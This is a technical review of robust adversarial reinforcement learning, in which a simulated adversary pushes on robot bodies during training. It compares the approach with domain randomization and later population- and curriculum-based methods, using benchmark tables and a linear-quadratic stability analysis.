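# Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning: Training Agents Against Destabilizing Adversaries

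## How the protagonist and adversary are trained

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains robot controllers in simulation. Two neural networks learn together, one controlling a simulated robot and the other pushing on the robot's body to make it fail. The aim is a controller that keeps working when the real robot, or the ground under it, differs from the simulation. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google introduced the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

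Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy, here a neural network, maps observations to actions. The return is the total reward over one attempt, called an episode. A learning algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network to make actions that lead to high returns more likely.

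One common test body is the Hopper, a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. Its policy takes as input 11 numbers describing the body's position and speed, sets the torques at three joints, and earns reward for hopping forward. The Hopper falls constantly early in training. Training through those falls on a physical robot would be slow, expensive and dangerous, so researchers usually use a physics simulator such as MuJoCo, which computes how jointed bodies move under forces and contacts.

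No simulator matches reality exactly, and roboticists call the differences the sim-to-real gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) attributes them to physical effects that the simulator omits, poor estimates of parameters such as mass, and the approximation of motion in discrete time steps. Friction is a particular problem because simulators often underestimate it, and the policy then sends motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

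### Modelling errors as forces

Pinto and colleagues build on an observation from control theory that an error in the model changes the motion just as an extra force would. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, a force against the motion of the simulated foot can reproduce the effect of the extra friction. A policy that withstood every possible force would therefore withstand every such error, without anyone having to list the errors in advance.

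The Hopper's torso shows how far this goes. Its standard mass is 3.53 kg. Suppose the real torso is 20% heavier, which adds 0.706 kg. At rest it weighs 0.706 × 9.81 ≈ 6.9 newtons more, so a steady downward push of 6.9 N on the simulated torso would stand in for the error. Once the torso accelerates, that push is wrong, because extra mass also brings extra inertia. Let m be the modelled mass, Δm the added mass, a the upward acceleration, g the acceleration due to gravity and F the upward force from the leg. Newton's second law for the heavier torso is

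(m + Δm) a = F − (m + Δm) g,

which rearranges to

m a = F − m g − Δm (g + a).

The last term is the missing force. It is 6.9 N at rest, about 21 N during a landing that accelerates the torso upward at 20 m/s², and zero in free fall. If the added mass is spread through the torso, the torso also becomes harder to rotate, and matching that effect requires a torque.

An adversary can reproduce the effect of the heavier torso exactly only if it can push in the right place and hard enough. In RARL's Hopper task it pushes only on the foot, and a downward push on a planted foot goes into the floor instead of loading the leg joints as extra torso weight would. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, includes a version of the RARL tasks in which each force component ranges from −3 to 3, less than half the force needed to mimic the heavier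 torso even at rest. Pinto's own environment code lets the user set the maximum, and its pendulum example sets it to 6.

Practice against one kind of push may help a policy handle other changes, such as a heavier torso, even if the adversary does not imitate them. The force argument alone does not establish this, but experiments support it, beginning with the 2017 simulations, in which RARL policies tolerated changes in mass and friction better than ordinary ones.

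### Roots in H-infinity control

The game between a controller and a disturbance is older than deep learning. In H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that dates from around 1980, engineers design controllers to limit the effect of the worst-case disturbance. They measure the gain, which is the largest possible ratio of the error's size to the size of the disturbance that causes it, and look for a controller that keeps it small. The small gain theorem guarantees that if this gain is at most γ, the system remains stable under any stable modelling error whose gain in the opposite direction, from error back to disturbance, is below 1/γ.

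Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this game into reinforcement learning, after presenting an earlier version at a conference. Morimoto and Doya pointed out that the disturbance from a modelling error can be strongly correlated, which makes the usual assumption of Gaussian noise unsafe. The torso's missing force is an example, since it rises and falls with the torso's own acceleration. They therefore trained a "disturber" alongside the controller. The controller maximizes, and the disturber minimizes, the long-run total of

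r + γ² w²,

where r is the ordinary reward and w is the size of the disturbance. The second term works as a price: a large push pays off for the disturber only if it costs the controller more than γ² w². Lowering γ makes pushes cheaper, and below some value the game has no solution.

On a simplified, linear pendulum, their learned controller closely matched the one calculated from H-infinity theory. They then trained a controller to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, and tested it on a 3 kg pendulum with a coefficient of 0.3. It still swung the pendulum up, while a standard reinforcement learning controller trained under the same conditions could not.

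RARL keeps this contest but uses larger neural networks, and it sets a hard limit on the adversary's force instead of penalizing it as Morimoto and Doya did. It also loses the stability guarantee, because its training neither measures nor bounds the gains that the small gain theorem depends on. Researchers still use the H-infinity version with deep networks. For example, *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies it to quadrotor drones.

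### The game and the training loop

RARL's contest is a zero-sum Markov game: a multi-step game with a changing state, in which one player's reward is the negative of the other's. The protagonist, with policy μ, learns the task. The adversary, with policy ν, learns to lower the protagonist's return. At step t both observe the state sₜ. The protagonist chooses an action aₜ, the adversary chooses a disturbance bₜ, and the simulator computes the next state from all three. The protagonist then receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ), and the adversary receives the same number with its sign reversed. Over an episode, the protagonist maximizes

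R₁(μ, ν) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ],

and the adversary maximizes

R₂(μ, ν) = −R₁(μ, ν).

Σₜ sums over the steps of the episode, and E is the average over random starting states and the randomness in both policies.

The two players choose their actions simultaneously, so the adversary does not see the torques that the protagonist is about to apply. This is a design choice; in the formulation that Zouitine and colleagues use, the adversary observes the protagonist's action before responding. The difference matters in the torso example because the missing force depends on acceleration, which depends on the current torques. Without seeing those torques, even an adversary that could apply unlimited force to the torso could only estimate the missing force.

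The ideal outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. At that point the return is

R₁* = max over μ of min over ν of R₁(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of R₁(μ, ν).

Exact methods for finding the equilibrium take time that grows exponentially with the number of available actions, which rules them out for continuous forces and torques. Pinto and colleagues approximate it by training the players in turns:

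1. Start both networks from random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the two policies together for a batch of episodes and record the states, both players' actions and both players' rewards.
3. Keep only the states and the protagonist's own actions and rewards. Feed them to a standard learning algorithm, which updates the protagonist. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, with fresh episodes each time.
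4. Freeze the updated protagonist and train the adversary in the same way, on new episodes and with its own actions and rewards.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle or the planned number of rounds runs out.

When one player's network is held fixed, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any single-agent algorithm can work on. The fixed adversary's pushes, for example, are part of the protagonist's environment, like gravity. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. Each player's network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Training ran for 100 iterations on the simplest task and 500 on the others. Alternating between the players does not guarantee reaching the equilibrium, because each update to one player changes the problem the other was solving.

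### Where the adversary pushes

The designer decides which body parts the adversary can reach. The original five tasks gave it these forces:

| Task | What the protagonist controls | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers the adversary sets per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Force on a cart that balances a pole | Centre of the pole | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | Six joints of a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 6 |
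| Swimmer | Two joints of a three-link swimmer | Centre of the body | 3 |
| Hopper | Three joints of a one-legged hopper | Foot | 2 |
| Walker2D | Six joints of a two-legged walker | Both feet | 4 |

The conference version by Pinto and colleagues adds a sixth task, a four-legged Ant with forces on each foot.

Pinto and colleagues preferred to choose the adversary's controls using what the designer knows about the robot's weak points. A simpler design would give the adversary the same controls as the protagonist, which they compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. Because the adversary exists only in simulation, it can also have "super-powers", abilities that the protagonist lacks. A modest example is pushing on a foot from outside, since the protagonist can move the foot only by turning the robot's joints. They also suggest letting the adversary change the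 friction or a body's mass during an episode, although the adversaries in their own tasks applied only forces. An adversary that controlled mass could produce the heavier torso directly. Zouitine and colleagues built their suite to allow this, with an adversary that sets physical parameters within a fixed range.

### How strong the adversary should be

The force limit determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues explain this using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. If the same policy runs in 100 simulators that differ in mass and friction, the ordinary average uses all 100 returns. CVaR at the 10% level uses only the ten lowest, so good results in easy simulators cannot make up for falls in hard ones. The objective is E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q], where ρ is the return and Q is the return at the chosen percentile.

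RARL's adversary steers each episode toward a low return, and Pinto and colleagues argue that this amounts to sampling from the worst cases without drawing those 100 simulators. On this account, the force limit replaces the percentage, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller fraction of worse cases. This is an intuition, and they give no formula for converting newtons into a percentile and no proof that one exists.

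*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalence with CVaR for a different kind of adversary, one that changes the probabilities of a system's transitions between states. The adversary has a budget η and can make any complete sequence of states at most η times as likely as before. With η = 10, it does the most damage by putting ten times the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes and none on the rest. The average outcome is then exactly the CVaR at the 10% level.

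RARL's adversary violates both conditions of that result. Reweighting can favour only events that were already possible, while a shove on the foot can produce motions that the undisturbed simulator would never generate. The budget of Chow and colleagues also covers the whole episode, so a large perturbation at one step leaves less for later ones. RARL limits each step separately, so its adversary can push at full force throughout. *ACReL* (2021) stays closer to the theorem because its learned adversary has a budget that runs down during the episode, and the adversary can move the system only to states that were already possible.

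RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the adversary can apply no force. If the adversary can knock the Hopper over whatever the protagonist does, the protagonist has nothing to learn from, because good and bad actions end in nearly the same return. Pinto and colleagues report that very large forces make training unstable well before that point.

They also warn against training with a fixed adversary, because the protagonist can overfit to its particular pushes. Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east in a crosswind. If the wind in each state always comes from the same side, the robot learns to lean against it by the right amount. It still leans when the wind stops, and may fall. Retraining the adversary reduces the problem, because the adversary no longer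 gets any reward for a push that the protagonist has learned to cancel. But Vinitsky and colleagues also apply their example to RARL, because its protagonist still faces only one adversary at a time.

### Domain randomization and EPOpt

The main alternative to an adversary is domain randomization, which trains the policy across randomly drawn simulator settings. The designer picks uncertain quantities, such as mass, friction or motor delay, and gives each a range. The simulator usually draws new values at the start of each episode, and training maximizes the average return over the draws. Muratore and colleagues note that some versions apply random forces at every step, which resembles RARL without the learning opponent.

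Because domain randomization optimizes an average, a policy can give up performance in a few difficult settings to gain a little in many easy ones. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by training on CVaR directly. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns, for example the worst 24. For the Hopper, the simulators varied in torso mass (from 3 to 9), friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Training on a small worst fraction from the start was unstable, a problem similar to that of an overly strong adversary, so in one set of experiments the first 100 of 200 iterations used every episode.

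EPOpt finds the hard cases by sorting, without a second policy. Each of its simulators keeps the same settings for the whole episode, while RARL's adversary reacts to the robot at every step. Unlike RARL, EPOpt can also learn from the target system, by shifting its range of simulators toward the ones that best explain data from that system.

Pinto and colleagues fairly objected that nobody can list every parameter in which a simulator might be wrong, but the EPOpt experiments weaken this objection. When Rajeswaran and colleagues held the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three quantities, the policy still coped with a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied too. RARL also requires its designer to choose the points of contact and the maximum force. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that when an adversary acts through the robot's own motors,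 a limited disturbance cannot represent large changes in mass or friction. Someone who knows that the payload will vary by 20% can enter that range directly into a randomized simulator, but has no comparable rule for converting it into a force on the Hopper's foot.

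## How robust the trained policies are in simulation

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL entirely in the MuJoCo simulator. They compared it only with ordinary training using TRPO, the algorithm that also updates both players in RARL. The results of such training depend heavily on chance (in Walker2D, only a small fraction of ordinary runs ends in a stable walk), so they trained 50 policies for each task, each from a different random seed. They then tested the policies without disturbances, against a newly trained adversary, and with changed mass and friction.

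Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning does not test the policies on a physical robot or compare RARL with domain randomization or with EPOpt, which appeared a year earlier. It also trains no policy against random pushes, so its results can show that RARL improves on training without disturbances, but not that the pushes have to come from a learned adversary.

### Performance without disturbances

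The abstract of the 2017 paper claims that RARL outperforms ordinary training even when no adversary is present. The returns of the best policy from each method support this on two tasks out of five:

| Task | Ordinary TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
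| Walker2D | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy outperforms the best policy from ordinary training by about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D, ties with it on the pendulum, and trails it by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Pinto and colleagues report that RARL's mean return over all seeds is higher on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solve. RARL's returns on Hopper also varied much less from run to run. Ordinary training can produce an equally good Hopper policy, but it does so less reliably. The adversary therefore helps someone who trains a single policy more than someone who can train 50 and keep the best.

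A later repetition in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller benefit. It trained RARL with TRPO and an adversary that applied forces to the body, using ten seeds and larger networks. Without disturbances, RARL's normalized return was 0.79 on the Hopper, against 0.78 for ordinary training. It was slightly lower on HalfCheetah (0.72 against 0.77) and Walker2D (0.84 against 0.85). With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, RARL scored higher on the Hopper (0.97 against 0.89) but lower on Walker2D (0.91 against 0.94). An adversary can improve undisturbed performance, but the effect depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

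### Attacks by new adversaries

For the second test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept higher returns than the ordinary ones, which is unsurprising because RARL trains policies against similar adversaries.

The adversaries' pushes were easy to interpret. When the pendulum's pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole and risked leaving its track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could slow down. On the Hopper, the adversary pushed against the foot's forward motion in the air and lifted the foot while it was on the ground. Lifting the foot reduced its grip, much as a slippery floor would, so in this case the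 adversary did imitate a realistic modelling error.

Vinitsky and colleagues looked for overfitting to one opponent, the problem in their crosswind example. The usual kind of random adversary does not solve it, because it draws each action from a bell curve around a mean. If the curve is narrow, the robot can still lean against the mean wind, and if it is wide, gusts from the north and south cancel out over a few steps. The robot needs to practice in a strong wind that blows from one side for a whole episode, without knowing in advance which side. Game theorists call a random choice between whole policies a mixed strategy, and some games have no equilibrium without one.

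Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), trains n adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. In the notation used for RARL, it solves

max over μ of min over ν₁, …, νₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ R₁(μ, νᵢ).

Once the robot has learned to counteract a wind from the north, an adversary that applies a wind from the south can do more damage. The adversaries differ only because their networks start from different random values and receive different training episodes. No term in the objective encourages them to differ, and if they all converged on the same attack, RAP would reduce to training with one adversary.

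Vinitsky and colleagues measured the overfitting by pairing each trained agent with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against their own opponent but very poorly against those from any other run, although all the adversaries had the same strength limit. Agents trained with three adversaries also held up against unfamiliar ones. A high return at the end of adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the agent may have learned only to beat the opponent it trained with.

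This experiment tests the single-adversary idea but does not replicate RARL, because its adversary adds a signal to the agent's motor commands instead of pushing on the body. The commands range from −1 to 1, and the adversary can shift each by at most 0.25. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL's hand-picked contact points may explain why Pinto and colleagues had better results with one adversary.

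Dong and colleagues ran the comparison with forces on the body. They also introduced their own method, ROLAH, because RAP gives weak opponents as much weight as strong ones. ROLAH keeps a group of ten adversaries. In each iteration it does the following:

1. Run the protagonist against all ten adversaries and estimate its return against each.
2. Update only the three adversaries that hold the protagonist to the lowest returns.
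3. Run all ten again, select the worst three, and update the protagonist on episodes with those three.

The protagonist trains on its average return against the 30% of adversaries that lower its return the most. This is a version of CVaR that ranks adversaries instead of simulators. Dong and colleagues prove that a group of adversaries cannot push the return lower than one ideal adversary could. The group still helps because training may leave a single adversary with a mediocre attack.

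After training with TRPO, they froze each policy and trained ten new adversaries against it. The normalized returns against the worst of these were:

| Task | Ordinary TRPO | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

RARL gave some protection on Hopper and almost none on the other two. It did better against random noise in the motor commands. On HalfCheetah, it and ROLAH both scored 0.76 with this noise, compared with 0.59 for ordinary training. When ROLAH updated all ten adversaries instead of only the worst three, its Hopper score against the worst new adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

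With PPO, however, RARL scored 0.88 on the Hopper, about the same as ROLAH's 0.87 and well above ordinary training's 0.65. On Walker2D it scored 0.51, between ordinary training at 0.30 and ROLAH at 0.71. Whether ROLAH's group of adversaries did better than RARL's single one on the Hopper therefore depended on the learning algorithm. Scores behind several of these averages varied widely between seeds, and ROLAH's 0.87, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.24.

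None of these methods guarantees stability. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) compares RARL with controllers that do. The comparison uses five simulated systems in which the disturbance stays within a known bound that depends on the system's state and sometimes on the control action. Engineers can use such a bound to calculate a simple linear controller and prove that it is stable. Donti and colleagues instead let a neural network choose the actions, but replace any action that fails the stability condition with the nearest one that satisfies it.

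They then searched for the most damaging disturbance within the bound, separately for each controller. The table gives the resulting losses, where lower is better and "unstable" means a loss orders of magnitude above the others:

| System | Plain PPO | RARL | PPO with the stability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic system 1 | Unstable | Unstable | 2321 |
| Synthetic system 2 | Unstable | Unstable | 1669 |
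| Cart-pole | 172.1 | 41.2 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 137.6 | 63.1 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid | Unstable | 2.17 | 8.91 |

RARL diverged on both synthetic systems, whose equations Donti and colleagues generated at random, and it often became unstable during training. On the other three systems it was much safer than plain PPO, and on the microgrid, a small power network, it had a lower loss than the guaranteed controller. An engineer could not have predicted from the method itself which three systems adversarial training would protect.

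### Changes in mass and friction

RARL was originally meant to help policies cross the sim-to-real gap. Changes in mass and friction test this more directly than new adversaries, which apply the kind of disturbance that RARL trains on. Pinto and colleagues trained every policy at the standard mass and friction, then varied these values in testing. They changed the mass of the pendulum's pole and the torso mass of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. They left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much. The RARL policies lost less return than the ordinary ones as the mass or friction moved away from its training value. When both changed together, RARL still clearly outperformed ordinary training on HalfCheetah and Hopper in most combinations.

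Vinitsky and colleagues added the missing comparison with domain randomization. They trained PPO agents with no adversary, one, three or five, and another set of agents with randomized mass and friction. For the Hopper, both quantities ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal values. For HalfCheetah and Ant, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. The final test consisted of eight new combinations that gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest. The average returns over ten seeds were:

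| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Three (RAP) | Five (RAP) | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against one adversary nearly doubled the Hopper's return but raised HalfCheetah's by only 1% and Ant's by 10%. In a separate set of tests that scaled the torso's mass and the friction of all parts together, one adversary lowered the Hopper's return by 7% and left the other two tasks' returns almost unchanged, while three adversaries raised the Hopper's return by 73%. With the total amount of training held constant, the Hopper's final test score rose as adversaries were added, up to three, and then generally declined.

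Domain randomization performed best on Hopper and Ant, but it had an advantage because its agents trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that supplied the test values. On Hopper, its returns were also more consistent than those of agents trained with a population of three adversaries. The population-trained agents had returns between 2080 and 2240 on five of the eight final tests, compared with 1560 to 1650 for domain randomization. On the other three tests, their returns were about 600, compared with about 1700 for domain randomization.

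Domain randomization can do worse than no robustness training if its range is badly chosen. This happened on HalfCheetah with a friction range of 0.1–0.9, even on the values the agent had trained on. The agent had become good at low friction but worse everywhere else. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on this task.

A small test on a simulated cart-pole gives less reason to prefer adversaries. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared trained RARL, RAP and plain PPO agents when noise, sudden steps, short impulses and repeating waves disturbed the pole, the motor commands and the sensor readings. Plain PPO matched or beat both adversarial methods in most of these tests. It withstood a sustained extra force of about 5 newtons on the cart, much more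 than the others could. RARL was best when random noise disturbed the motor commands. Balancing a pole is easy, and an agent that already does it well may gain little from an adversary.

### RARL among current methods

These studies differ in their learning algorithms, disturbances and test ranges, which makes their results hard to combine. Zouitine and colleagues built their benchmark suite partly for this reason. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. Its main experiment covers 20 algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and six standard. Some learn by interacting with a simulator, as RARL does, and others learn from fixed datasets. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds. They tested those that learn in a simulator under 110 changed conditions, and those that learn from datasets under another 110, on a partly different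 set of tasks. On the locomotion tasks, the conditions change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. Scores on these tasks are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

Both groups' scores fell as severity increased. The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level, but their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, at the most severe level, where a robot would need it most.

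Chen and colleagues included two versions of RARL, one with PPO and one with TRPO. On Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the adversary pushed on the same body parts as in the original 2017 paper, with a force of up to 5 N. They also adapted RARL to tasks beyond locomotion, such as a racing game in which the adversary pushed on the car's body. There they started the adversary late and set its force to zero part of the time.

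Methods that perturb the simulator during training reportedly scored 6.6 points above the standard algorithms they build on, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 9.6. This is an average over two methods in a family that includes RARL and domain randomization, so it does not measure RARL's contribution alone.

A second set of tests on the Hopper separated the sources of disturbance. Among the methods that learn in a simulator, domain randomization with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, did best under changed dynamics and delays, while ATLA-SA, whose adversary corrupts the agent's observations, did best under errors in observations and actions. RARL led in none of the four categories, although it is designed for changed dynamics. However, the dynamics tests were far from its training conditions. One was a 60 N push to the torso, which is 12 times the limit used in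 RARL's training and on a part of the body where its Hopper adversary never applies force.

The ranking also depends on more than the choice between an adversary and randomization. SAC and related algorithms generally scored higher than PPO and its relatives on the locomotion tasks, whichever robustness method they used. Training with domain randomization also included variations of up to 10% in gravity, body shape and motor strength, the same quantities that the main experiment changed. ATLA-SA had about 5 million training steps, against 2 million for RARL. A fairer test would use the same learning algorithm for RARL and domain randomization, but the main experiment includes domain randomization only with SAC and RARL only with PPO and TRPO.

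## Why training can become unstable and how later methods limit the adversary

RARL's alternating updates can fail even on a system with one state variable. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using the linear-quadratic model, a standard test case in control theory. They gave both players exact gradients, so neither neural networks nor noisy estimates caused the failures.

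In this model, a state x measures how far the system is from its target, for example how far a pole leans. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u is the protagonist's control, w is the adversary's force, and A, B and C are fixed numbers (matrices in larger systems). Each player responds in proportion to the state, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find K and L. Substituting gives

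x′ = (A − BK − CL) x.

If the size of the multiplier in brackets is below 1, x shrinks toward zero and the system is stable, but if it is above 1, x grows without limit.

The protagonist minimizes, and the adversary maximizes, the sum over all steps of

Qx² + Rᵤu² − R_w w².

The first two terms penalize the protagonist for error and effort. The last term penalizes the adversary for the force it applies, as in Morimoto and Doya's game.

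In Zhang and colleagues' example, A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Rᵤ = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. The multiplier is therefore 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the cost at each step is (1 + K² − 2.0736L²)x².

### A controller that is stable only when undisturbed

Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no adversary. The multiplier is 0.63, so the error shrinks by 37% at every step and the controller looks safe.

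If K is now frozen while the adversary trains, the multiplier is 0.63 + 0.15L, which reaches 1 when L is about 2.47. At that point each step still adds 22.16x² to the protagonist's cost, while the penalty for the adversary's force is only 12.62x². Since x no longer shrinks, the total cost grows without bound. The adversary has no best response, because more force always benefits it until the system is unstable. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the adversary's updates led straight into the unstable region, even with a learning step of 10⁻¹⁰.

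The H-infinity norm reveals the problem before training. It is the gain that H-infinity control limits, here the square root of the largest possible ratio of the protagonist's total charges to the adversary's, starting from x = 0. In this example it equals

(0.15/1.44) √(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|).

A controller is robustly stabilizing if it is stable without the adversary and its norm is below 1. It then stays stable against the adversary's best response. The table compares three controllers, with costs for a start at x = 1:

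| K | Multiplier with no adversary | H-infinity norm | Adversary's best L | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | None | Unbounded |
| −5.4957 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.8834 | 34.0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | −2.5606 | 54.1 |

At K = −6.6, the adversary could still destabilize the system by moving L to about −4.87. It stops earlier because, at that point, its penalty of 49.1x² per step would exceed the 44.6x² it inflicts. Every K between about −8.22 and −3.78 stabilizes the undisturbed system, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stabilizing.

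### A controller that depends on the adversary's push

The alternating scheme can still become unstable when it starts from a robustly stabilizing policy. When training starts at K = −6.6, the adversary trains to its best response, L = −2.5606. The multiplier is then −0.65, so the system is still stable at this point.

The next phase freezes L and trains the protagonist. The adversary's penalty for using force is now 2.0736 × 2.5606² × x² ≈ 13.6x², which is subtracted from the protagonist's cost. Because the adversary can no longer reduce its force, the protagonist can lower its own cost by letting x stay large. Its cost per step is (K² − 12.6)x², which turns negative once K rises above about −3.55. The multiplier is 2.32 + 0.45K and reaches 1 at K ≈ −2.92. As K rises toward that value, the total cost falls toward minus infinity.

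The cost falls continuously as K moves from −6.6 to −2.92, so gradient descent leads directly to instability. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens even with tiny learning steps if the protagonist trains for long enough. Near K = −2.92, the controller cannot stabilize the system without the adversary, because the multiplier is then 1.38. It relies on the adversary's frozen push, much as the robot in Vinitsky and colleagues' crosswind example relies on the wind it leans against.

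### The double-loop algorithm

The remedy is to let the adversary respond fully after every small change to the protagonist:

1. Start from a robustly stabilizing K.
2. Hold K fixed and train the adversary to its best response, starting from L = 0.
3. Make one small update to K against that response.
4. Return to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning step, every K along the way is robustly stabilizing and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The guaranteed convergence is slow, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/N after N protagonist updates. The example improves faster at first. From K = −6.6, the theorem allows a learning step of up to about 0.018, and one update of that size moves K to about −5.79 and reduces the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0, close to the equilibrium's 34.0.

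The theorem does not cover a start at K = −4.6. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues first adjust K until its H-infinity norm is below 1, then begin the game. After this adjustment, even a simpler scheme with one update per player per turn reached the equilibrium. In other simulations, training failed from a robustly stabilizing start under some schemes that gave the adversary several updates per turn but too few to reach its best response.

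Calculating the norm requires the system's equations or an estimate from data. One NeurIPS reviewer asked why an engineer who knows the matrices would not use classical robust control instead. That is a strong objection for a small linear system, and the analysis is more useful for diagnosing RARL than for designing controllers.

Neither the failures nor the guarantee formally carries over to RARL in MuJoCo. RARL caps the adversary's force instead of penalizing it. If the linear example did the same, with a cap of W, the controller with K = −4.6 would eventually keep x within about 0.41W, and the protagonist would have no force penalty to exploit. But a Hopper's dynamics are nonlinear, and one bounded push can make it fall beyond recovery. RARL also starts from random networks, which usually cannot keep the Hopper upright even without an adversary. The linear example still gives a reason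 to distrust long training against a frozen opponent, and it shows that a protagonist that behaves well without disturbances is not necessarily a safe starting point for adversarial training.

### Starting with a less rational adversary

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning to withstand it. An adversary that is too strong can leave the final policy less robust. They limit the adversary with a stability condition from H-infinity control. Other methods instead change the adversary's training or its reward.

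Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, make the adversary choose badly at first. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), rewards the adversary for randomness as well as for damage. If J(s, b) is the protagonist's expected return after the adversary applies disturbance b in state s, the adversary picks b with probability proportional to

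exp(−J(s, b)/α).

The temperature α controls how rational the adversary is. Suppose it can choose between two pushes, one of which lowers the return by 1 more than the other. It chooses the more damaging push 52% of the time at α = 10, 73% at α = 1, and almost always at α = 0.1. The adversary pushes at random when the temperature is infinite and becomes RARL's fully rational opponent when it is zero.

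QARL draws α from a probability distribution and shifts this distribution toward zero during training, which makes the adversary stronger. Each shift must keep the protagonist's estimated return above a chosen threshold, and a second limit keeps each shift small.

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds, using SAC as the learning algorithm. To measure performance, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. To measure robustness, they removed the adversary and varied properties such as mass and friction. These are the average changes relative to SAC trained without an adversary:

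| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The force curriculum uses QARL's automatic schedule but raises the adversary's maximum force instead of its rationality. Its poor result suggests that QARL's success does not come from starting with gentle pushes. QARL may work because its protagonist faces strong pushes from the beginning, at moments when they are less likely to be fatal.

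In a maze task, the adversary blew wind at a four-legged robot. RARL converged to a poor policy, while the robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and walk with the others. The QARL robot could still reach the goal in wind four times as strong as in training.

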